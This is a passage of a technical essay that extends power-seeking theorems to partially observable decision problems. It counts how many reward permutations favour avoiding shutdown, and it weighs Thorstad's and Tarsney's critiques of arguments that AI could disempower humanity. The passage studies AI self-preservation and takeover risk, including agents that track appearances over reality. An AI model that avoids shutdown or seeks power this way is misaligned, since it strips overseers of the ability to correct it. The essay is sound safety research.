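Blackwell showed that a finite MDP always has a fixed rule from states to actions that is optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. The closest available result for finite POMDPs concerns near-optimal plans. In 2002, *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, proved that for any margin ε above zero, some single plan is within ε of optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. In the sensor problem, for example, an agent that waits for a lead of five errs once in 1,025 attempts, so its plan is within 0.001 of optimal in average reward per step.

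Limited memory is also enough for a near-optimal plan. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves that, for any starting belief and any ε above zero, every finite POMDP has a finite-memory plan within ε of the best long-run average (theorem 2.8). Such a plan has finitely many memory states. The agent chooses its action based on its current memory state, then updates that state using the action and the next observation. If the agent gets no observations, the plan can be a list of actions that eventually repeats.

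The memory can't always consist of the most recent steps. Chatterjee and colleagues give a five-state example in which an initial signal tells the agent which of two subsystems it has entered. The same arbitrarily long sequence of actions and signals can then occur in either subsystem, but the right behaviour differs between them. An agent that remembers the first signal can achieve an average reward of 5/6, while one that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps can't do better than 1/2.

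In their proof, the agent keeps a coarser record than its belief. After finitely many steps, the agent can get close to a belief from which some plan's long-run average reward depends only on the hidden state at that point. Chatterjee and colleagues group the possible hidden states by this average, and the agent tracks which states each group could have led to by now. There are finitely many such records, and the agent periodically restarts the plan from the point that matches its current record.

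A small example in the paper shows why the groups matter. Two hidden states swap places at every step, and the agent initially assigns them probabilities of ¼ and ¾. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other action does the opposite. Both states are always possible, so an agent that records only which states are possible has the same record at every step and earns ½ on average. An agent that also tracks which state is currently more probable earns ¾ on average.

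Under discounting, an optimal plan can choose its actions from the current belief alone. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether near-optimal plans of this kind always exist for long-run averages. Even if they do, tracking the exact belief may require memory that grows without limit.

### Repairing the shutdown results

Finite-memory plans provide a replacement for the recurrent state distributions used in theorem 6.13. Under such a plan, the hidden state and the memory state together form a finite Markov chain, so the long-run fraction of time spent in each hidden state exists. The long-run option set consists of these fractions for every finite-memory plan, along with all their averages and limits. It is compact, and theorem 2.8 implies that its highest value under r is the best long-run average reward, even if no plan achieves it.

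Let A and B now be the long-run option sets after actions a′ and a, and suppose B contains a copy of A. The same swap argument then shows that, for every reward function on the hidden states, starting with a has a higher long-run value than starting with a′ under at least as many permutations as it has a lower one. This holds even if no optimal plan exists, because it compares the values that plans can approach.

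It still has consequences for what agents do. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the long-run value is also the limit of the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ, as γ approaches 1. An orbit has finitely many members, so there is a smallest difference among the members where the two long-run values differ. If ε is below that difference and γ is close enough to 1, every deterministic plan within ε of the better action's value must start with that action. Rosenberg and colleagues proved that such near-optimal plans exist in every finite POMDP. But ε has to depend on the orbit, because the smallest difference can be arbitrarily close to zero.

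The earlier rule for guaranteed outcomes extends to shutdown in the long run, but the agent only needs to be able to approach certainty. Suppose one action puts the agent in a terminal state, "off", and, for each of n other states, other actions let it get arbitrarily close to certain of staying there forever. Then at least n times as many permutations favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. The same swaps prove this, because after each swap the other actions can approach the old reward of "off", even if no plan achieves it.

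In the sensor problem with unlimited looks, n is 2, so Go has the higher value in four of the six arrangements of 3, 2 and 1, and Stop has it in the other two. The original definition counted none for Go and two for Stop.

POWER also has a limit as γ approaches 1, and only the guaranteed rate of convergence is lost. For each reward function, the best value per step converges, and when the rewards are bounded, so does its average over D.

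### What no algorithm can decide

In a small MDP, we can check a power-seeking claim by solving the problem for every permutation of the rewards. No general procedure of this kind exists for long-run rewards in POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues credit Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) with proving that even approximating the best long-run average is undecidable, including when the agent receives no observations. Even if the best average is guaranteed to be either at least x + ε or at most x − ε, no algorithm can distinguish the two cases for every finite POMDP.

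This applies to a choice between shutdown and survival. Suppose Stop leads to a terminal state with reward x and Go leads into an arbitrary POMDP. An algorithm that always identified the better action would also solve the undecidable problem.

If Go is better than Stop by at least ε, a search through all finite-memory plans will eventually find one that proves it, because the long-run average of each plan is computable. If Stop is better, the search may run forever. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the problem as complete for the recursively enumerable problems, those in which a search can confirm every "yes" but not necessarily every "no". With a discount rate below 1, the problem is decidable, because a long enough finite horizon gives the value to any desired accuracy.

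A symmetry proof can compare two branches even when we can't calculate the value of either. Suppose both contain relabelled versions of the same intractable POMDP, but the second also offers an extra exit. Because the second contains a copy of the first, it is better under at least as many permutations as it is worse. A proposed relabelling is easy to check no matter how hard the branches are to solve.

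### Cases where everything stays finite

A fixed deadline makes the set of plans finite. With T steps, the agent has one decision point at the first step, at most |Ω| at the second, and so on up to |Ω|ᵀ⁻¹ at the last. With five steps, the tiger problem has 31 decision points and 3³¹ deterministic plans, about 600 trillion. That is too many to list, but the arguments that use a finite set of options now apply.

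But a deadline can also destroy a symmetry. In the sensor problem, limiting the number of looks gives the agent an optimal plan, but some orbits then favour Stop again.

The set of reachable beliefs is also finite if the hidden state and the agent's action determine the next state and the observation, and only the starting state is uncertain. With a combination lock, for example, the dial moves exactly as the agent turns it, and only the combination is unknown. Littman and later Bonet studied these problems, which are called deterministic POMDPs. After any history, each possible starting state has either led to one particular current state or been ruled out by an observation. With N hidden states, each starting state therefore has at most N + 1 possible outcomes, so there are at most (N + 1)ᴺ reachable beliefs.

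For ten states, this bound is about 26 billion. The belief MDP is still finite, and once γ is close enough to 1, the same rule from beliefs to actions stays optimal as γ rises toward 1. The agent can learn from its observations at most N − 1 times, because each informative observation rules out at least one starting state. The bound doesn't apply to the tiger problem, because its sounds are noisy, or to the shaken coin, because its movement is random.

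Limiting the agent's memory works too, provided the agent doesn't randomise. With m memory states and a fixed initial one, there are at most |A|^m × m^(m|Ω|) deterministic plans. For five memory states in the tiger problem, this bound is about 2.4 billion. Since every plan again gives a finite Markov chain, the ranking of any two plans can change only finitely often as γ varies. So for a fixed starting belief, one of these plans is optimal among them for every γ close enough to 1.

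If the agent can act randomly, there can again be no best policy. Suppose the sensor agent has three memory states, for leaning towards x, undecided and leaning towards y. Each report moves it one state towards the room named. If it already leans that way, another report for the same room makes it leave with probability e, and otherwise its memory state doesn't change. With e = 1, it leaves by the correct exit 16/17 of the time. As e shrinks, the agent has more time to correct a mistaken leaning, and its success rate rises towards 64/65. But at e = 0 it never leaves, so no value of e maximizes long-run reward, even for an agent this small.

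Turner has argued that infinite sets are not much of a worry because a real mind can consider only finitely many outcomes, with finitely many actions and a finite horizon. This is a good answer to the worry about maxima, since an agent that compares finitely many options always has a best one. It helps less with the symmetry, because the finite list has to contain the copies, and the agent's limits may remove exactly those plans. For example, a sensor agent that never waits for a lead of more than five is right at most 1,024 times in 1,025, so Stop is still better in most arrangements of rewards such as 10,000, 9,999 and 0 over z, g1 and g2.

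## Agents that plan approximately or are trained

Exact planning in a POMDP is rarely feasible, so practical planners take shortcuts, and trained agents may not plan at all. Theorem 3.6 of Turner and Tadepalli can still apply to them because it doesn't assume optimal choices. It requires only that permuting the goal flips the choice often enough, and we can check that condition for cruder procedures too. The calculations below are new except where the text names a source.

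### Procedures that use only expected utilities

Turner and Tadepalli's definition A.12 calls a procedure EU-determined if its choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, given as lists of unlabeled numbers. Choosing the highest number and choosing the lowest are both examples. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold.

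The table shows these procedures applied to the choice between shutdown, a cherry and an apple, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns covers two permutations of these rewards. The first four rows follow Turner and Tadepalli.

| Procedure | P(shutdown) if its reward is 10 | if 5 | if 0 | Permutations favouring survival / shutdown / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose the best | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
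| choose the worst | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| satisfice, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| better of two random draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

The satisficer is indifferent in four permutations, but it never favours shutdown, so it still meets the two-to-one bound.

The n-to-one bound of theorem A.13 covers every EU-determined procedure. Its proof uses the facts that relabelling the options and the utilities together leaves the list of expected utilities unchanged, and that enlarging a set of options never makes the procedure less likely to choose from that set. Neither fact depends on whether the agent sees the state. An option can be a lottery over hidden states, as in the nine-state problem, so the same bound holds there for a noisy or lazy agent as for an optimal one.

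When there is no copy, randomness can itself create a tendency. In the unreliable-sensor problem with q = 0.8, Stop offers one lottery and Go offers three different ones. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, a Boltzmann agent at T = 1 favours Stop in 4 of the 6 permutations, as an exact planner does. At T = 5 it favours Go in all six. Even when z has the reward of 10, it chooses Go about 52% of the time, because a noisy choice can land on Go in three ways and on Stop in only one. This tendency is weak evidence about the agent's goals, since adding more bad plans to Go would strengthen it.

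### Training in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also ask how often various procedures leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The game is partially observable because the screen shows one room at a time. Their results range from proofs to informal arguments.

| What they permute | Procedure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards for the five first moves | trial and error | 4 to 1 against climbing down | proof, assuming enough exploration |
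| rewards for screens at step 1,000 | exact maximisation | at least n to 1 for leaving | proof, assuming how many screens each choice allows |
| weights of four kinds of item | exact maximisation | 3 to 1 for leaving | analysis of reachable inventories |
| weights of four kinds of item | trained network | some tendency to leave | informal argument |

In the trial-and-error case, the agent makes 100 trials, explores with a small probability ε in each, and then settles on the move that seems best. It finds the best move with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. The proof treats this bound as nearly 1, but it is 92% at ε = 0.1 and only 22% at ε = 0.01.

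For the screens, n is the number that require leaving the room divided by the number that don't, rounded down. The game is deterministic, so each plan ends at a definite screen and no probabilities have to match. A player who leaves and comes back can finish at a screen that a player who never left could also reach. Turner and Tadepalli count such screens among those that don't require leaving, so the chance of leaving is at least as high as the chance of finishing at a screen that requires it.

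With item weights, a player who stays can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with the sword's, the torch's and the amulet's in turn gives three copies.

The argument about trained networks assumes that training starts from a fixed network, uses the weighted item count as its reward and returns a policy. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room whatever the weights are, so permuting them can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an algorithm that could explore three more rooms could be redirected from the key to a sword by swapping their weights. But they also say that a player who explores those rooms can finish with both items. If both weights are positive, a perfect maximiser would therefore always leave the first room, so the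 swap matters only if training is imperfect. They speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, and they expect this of Go-Explore, which explores much better than DQN.

A network may also need memory before training can retarget it. In the corridor with two look-alike junctions, a network that responds only to the current observation reaches g2 at most a quarter of the time, however much it explores or is trained.

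### QMDP: assuming that uncertainty will vanish

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, is a planner that assumes the agent will see the state from the next step on. It first solves the underlying MDP as if the state were visible, which gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At belief b, it then chooses the action with the highest average

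Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

These averages are the tighter upper bound on value discussed earlier. QMDP isn't EU-determined in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because it compares the expected utilities of plans the agent may be unable to carry out.

In the unreliable-sensor problem, QMDP values Go at the higher of the two exit rewards, whatever q is. The table compares QMDP with an exact planner for q = 0.8 and rewards of 10, 9 and 0. Each row again covers two permutations.

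| Reward at z | Rewards at g1 and g2 | QMDP's value for Go | True value of Go | QMDP's choice | Exact choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 0 | 9 | 7.2 | Stop | Stop |
| 9 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 8 | Go | Stop |
| 0 | 10 and 9 | 10 | 9.8 | Go | Go |

QMDP goes in 4 of the 6 permutations, and the exact planner goes in 2. Even with a useless sensor, QMDP chooses as an exact planner with a perfect sensor would, because it mistakenly plans as if it will know the state. By theorem 3.6, it therefore has the same two-to-one tendency in every orbit.

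The mistake causes little loss on average, but the loss can be large for particular goals. If the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, QMDP goes when it should stop with probability (1 − q)/3, and its average loss is (1 − q)²/12. At q = 0.8, these are about 6.7% and 0.003. With a useless sensor and rewards of 9 at z and 10 and 0 at the exits, QMDP gives up a certain 9 for an average of 5.

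More generally, whenever the agent is certain of its current state, QMDP chooses as a fully observing agent would. Proposition 6.9's conclusion about optimal actions then applies to QMDP's choices if the underlying MDP meets the proposition's conditions, however poor the sensors are. QMDP also avoids infinitely many plans because it solves a finite MDP. With γ below 1, the value it gives an action is the highest of finitely many dot products with r, one for each fixed rule from states to actions, so the original swap argument works without suprema.

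QMDP can also lack a tendency that an exact planner has. In the earlier example of the lit and dark rooms, an exact planner prefers the lit room in 16 of the 24 arrangements of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the dark room in 4. QMDP gives each room the value of its better exit, so it prefers each room in 12 arrangements.

For the same reason, QMDP assigns no value to information itself. In the tiger problem, it listens until it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, but only because listening costs less than opening the wrong door. If we add an action that does nothing and costs 0.5, while listening costs 1, QMDP ranks it above listening at every belief. An agent that starts out considering both doors equally likely to hide the tiger therefore waits forever.

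### Point-based planners

A point-based planner computes good plans for a finite list of beliefs and reuses them at other beliefs. A well-known example is point-based value iteration, published by Pineau, Gordon and Thrun in 2003. At each belief on its list, the planner finds the best plan it can build from the plans already stored, and it stores that plan's value α(s) for every hidden state s. At any other belief, it estimates the value using whichever stored plan does best there. If the initial estimate is low enough, the planner's estimates are lower bounds on what the agent can achieve, unlike QMDP's, which are upper bounds.

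The choice of which beliefs to plan over can introduce a preference that the problem doesn't justify. Suppose a building has two identical wings, each with a pair of look-alike rooms, a perfect sensor and two exits. The wings have separate controls, so a plan for one doesn't work in the other. An exact planner favours each wing equally often. An unjustified preference can arise if an approximate planner's list of beliefs covers both possible sensor reports in the left wing but only one in the right.

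The planner has one stored plan for the right wing, which reaches the better exit from one room and the worse exit from the other. It therefore values the right wing at the average of its two exit rewards, as with the dark room, and the left wing at the higher of its two, as with the lit room. With exit rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it favours the left wing in 16 arrangements and the right in 4.

We can restore the balance by adding the missing belief. In general, suppose a pairwise relabelling preserves the dynamics and sensors, and the list contains the relabelled version of every belief on it. If the initial estimate and the tie-breaking rule also respect the relabelling, then by induction on the number of updates, each stored plan has a partner with the same values under the relabelled reward. Planners that choose beliefs by random simulation can satisfy the condition on average. A single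 run may favour one wing, but each wing is equally likely to benefit, which is enough because retargetability concerns the probabilities of choices.

This works for full symmetries, but a one-way copy isn't enough. The swap argument assumes that extra options can't lower the value of a branch, but they can for a point-based planner. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter room x or y and has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. Both rooms have a back door worth 7. The planner's list contains only the belief that gives x a probability of 0.9. The planner stores the back-door plan and values the branch at 7.

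If the agent also has a side exit worth 10 from x and 0 from y, the planner stores that exit instead of the back door, because the exit is worth 9 at the listed belief. Before the sensor report, the agent is equally likely to be in either room, so the stored plan is worth 5. The extra exit therefore lowers the planner's estimate from 7 to 5, although the back door is still there. If another action led to a guaranteed reward of 6, the new exit would make the planner avoid the branch. Listing the belief that gives y a probability of 0.9 would prevent this.

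### Counting every permutation equally

Knowing that a procedure is retargetable isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The theorems count every permutation of a goal once, while designers choose goals deliberately. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this designer neutrality. A prediction has to account for the choices designers make, and the claim that those choices are likely to go wrong needs a separate argument.

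In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the point with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions creates many more permutations of the values that favour crime, but doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one.

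Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best reply. He treats all permutations alike to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, so the result describes a default tendency. Predicting danger from that tendency also requires the premise that designers can't be confident they have trained it away before deployment. Tarsney says it's unclear whether that will be hard.

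Much depends on this premise. Suppose n members of an orbit favour survival for each one that favours shutdown, and each shutdown-favouring member is k times as likely as each of the others to become the agent's goal. The odds of survival are then n to k. When n is 2, designers need only a modest preference for shutdown-friendly goals (k = 2) to cancel the tendency. Even a very large n may not preserve it, because Thorstad's example suggests that k may grow along with n, since adding bad options doesn't make a well-raised person more likely to choose one.

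Partial observability strengthens the objection. With an imperfect sensor, the number of guaranteed copies in the sensor problem falls from 2 to 0, and some orbits favour Stop before designers have any influence. If goals are rewards on infinitely many beliefs, there is no way to give every permutation equal probability. The objection seems right to me as a criticism of forecasts, but it doesn't affect the theorems.

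### Rewards and the goals of trained agents

A reward function used in training need not become the trained agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward changes a network during training, but that the network may not pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since written that the 2021 paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's target.

The 2022 theorem avoids part of this problem because retargetability can be a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The policy doesn't have to pursue the reward. The theorem requires only that permuting the reward before training changes the resulting behaviour in the right way, and whether it does is an empirical question. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that collected keys and ignored chests. If training with the two rewards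 swapped also produced a key collector, the process would not be retargetable from keys to chests.

Partial observability makes this objection stronger too, because a goal about the world and a goal about appearances can earn the same reward throughout training. Thorstad recounts how an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. If the coin machine has a glass lid, training can't distinguish the goal of having the coin heads up from the goal of seeing heads. While the lid is glass, both kinds of goal favour leaving the machine on by two to one, but if someone later closes the box, only goals about the coin still do.

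Theory gives some reason to expect capable agents to track something like a belief. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove that any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations. The proof uses resets to recreate the same history and probe the agent repeatedly, and it still holds when the resets only approximately restore the intended belief. The result is a theorem about optimal agents, not a measurement of what trained networks contain. A model that predicts observations may also leave the hidden states behind them undetermined, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent's goals concern those states.

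### How many ways there are to be off

Thorstad's 2026 paper also describes a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. An agent that enters can move freely inside but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter, shutdown avoidance has an easy fix. If they would instead see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to whether they would avoid an ordinary shutdown.

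In an MDP, the states are what the agent sees, so it is reasonable to say that the agent's sensors and the environment determine how many there are, and that an analyst can't invent more at will. In a POMDP, the sensors determine only the observations, and an analyst can often split a hidden state without changing anything the agent could notice.

The sensor problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose we split "off" into two equally likely hidden states, depending on whether an internal clock stopped on an odd or an even tick. The only change is that rewards can now depend on the clock. Before the split, some orbits favoured Stop for every q below 1. Now Stop leads to an even lottery, which the agent can match after Go by ignoring its sensor, so no orbit favours Stop, whatever q is. For example, with q = 0.8 and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the four final states, Go is better in 16 of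 the 24 permutations.

So partial observability strengthens the objection that the count depends on the description. It also makes Dreamland harder to build, because for goals about hidden states, a large Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent can steer between its states. If the sheep shuffle themselves at random, the agent has only one lottery available, however many sheep there are.

### From shutdown to disempowerment

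Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. They concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues only conjectured a link between the two. Citing Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

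A defender can reply that avoiding shutdown would be worrying in itself, because it removes a way of correcting an agent that misbehaves, but this is a weaker conclusion than catastrophe. Partial observability slightly weakens the link between gaining POWER and causing catastrophe, because POWER at a belief can rise when the agent merely learns something.

Thorstad (2024) also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Replacing states with beliefs doesn't affect this objection, since a belief records what the agent knows about the state, not what it values. The theorems do allow for agents with moral goals, because a reward function can express many of those. How much weight such goals deserve is again a question of whether to count all reward functions equally.

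### Power without relabelling

Tarsney's critique, which is partly a defence, uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes, because he thinks the existing theorems assume too much about rewards and environments. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and the branches at each chance node have fixed probabilities. The agent's power at a node depends on which lotteries over outcomes it can bring about from there.

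This framework covers POMDPs with a deadline, at least for goals about the final hidden state. Each choice node can represent a history of actions and observations, and each chance node the arrival of the next observation. A final chance node then draws the hidden state from the agent's belief at the deadline. The lotteries available in this tree are exactly those that an agent with memory can produce in the POMDP, so Tarsney's results apply unchanged.

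He draws utility functions at random from a distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no region of possible utilities and almost never makes all outcomes equal. He then compares two branches in three ways:

- If one branch offers every lottery that the other does and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it.
- If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction, a random agent almost certainly chooses the larger.
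- If the larger set contains only a relabelled version of the smaller one, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but need not be more likely.

Tarsney gives an example of the last case. Going up gives a lottery over outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one. But both lower lotteries are better than the upper one exactly when outcome 2 is better than outcome 1, so each direction is better equally often. The second lower lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway. Branches that spread probability over the same outcomes are common when agents are unsure of the state, so partial observability makes this weakness more important.

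Plain inclusion is much less fragile because it needs no symmetry. Tarsney uses it to defend survival as a convergent goal: an agent that survives could usually do nothing, and so get roughly the lottery it would have got by being destroyed. Inclusion fails in the original sensor problem because an agent that has chosen Go can no longer reach z. If each room also has an off switch leading to z, and only the final state matters, Go is at least as good as Stop under every reward function and for every q, because the agent can still shut down later. With uniform rewards and q = 0.8, Go is strictly better 60% of the time and the two tie otherwise.

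The interiority result can't apply to shutdown if "off" is one of the outcomes and the agent can choose an option that guarantees it, because that option is a corner of the set of all lotteries and so not in the interior. Tarsney can apply the result to survival because he treats death as leading to whatever happens without the agent, which is usually a mixture of outcomes.

The inclusion argument also applies to information, since an agent can always ignore a free observation. Tarsney admits that real choices can rarely be ranked so neatly, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal ranks every pair of options, so in many situations we can't predict an agent's choice without knowing its goals. Partial observability adds cases like this, such as a choice between two sensors that each reveal something the other misses.

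Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In a POMDP, that requires knowledge as well as control. In the sensor problem, even an agent with two perfectly reliable exits can reach the exit it wants at most a fraction q of the time.
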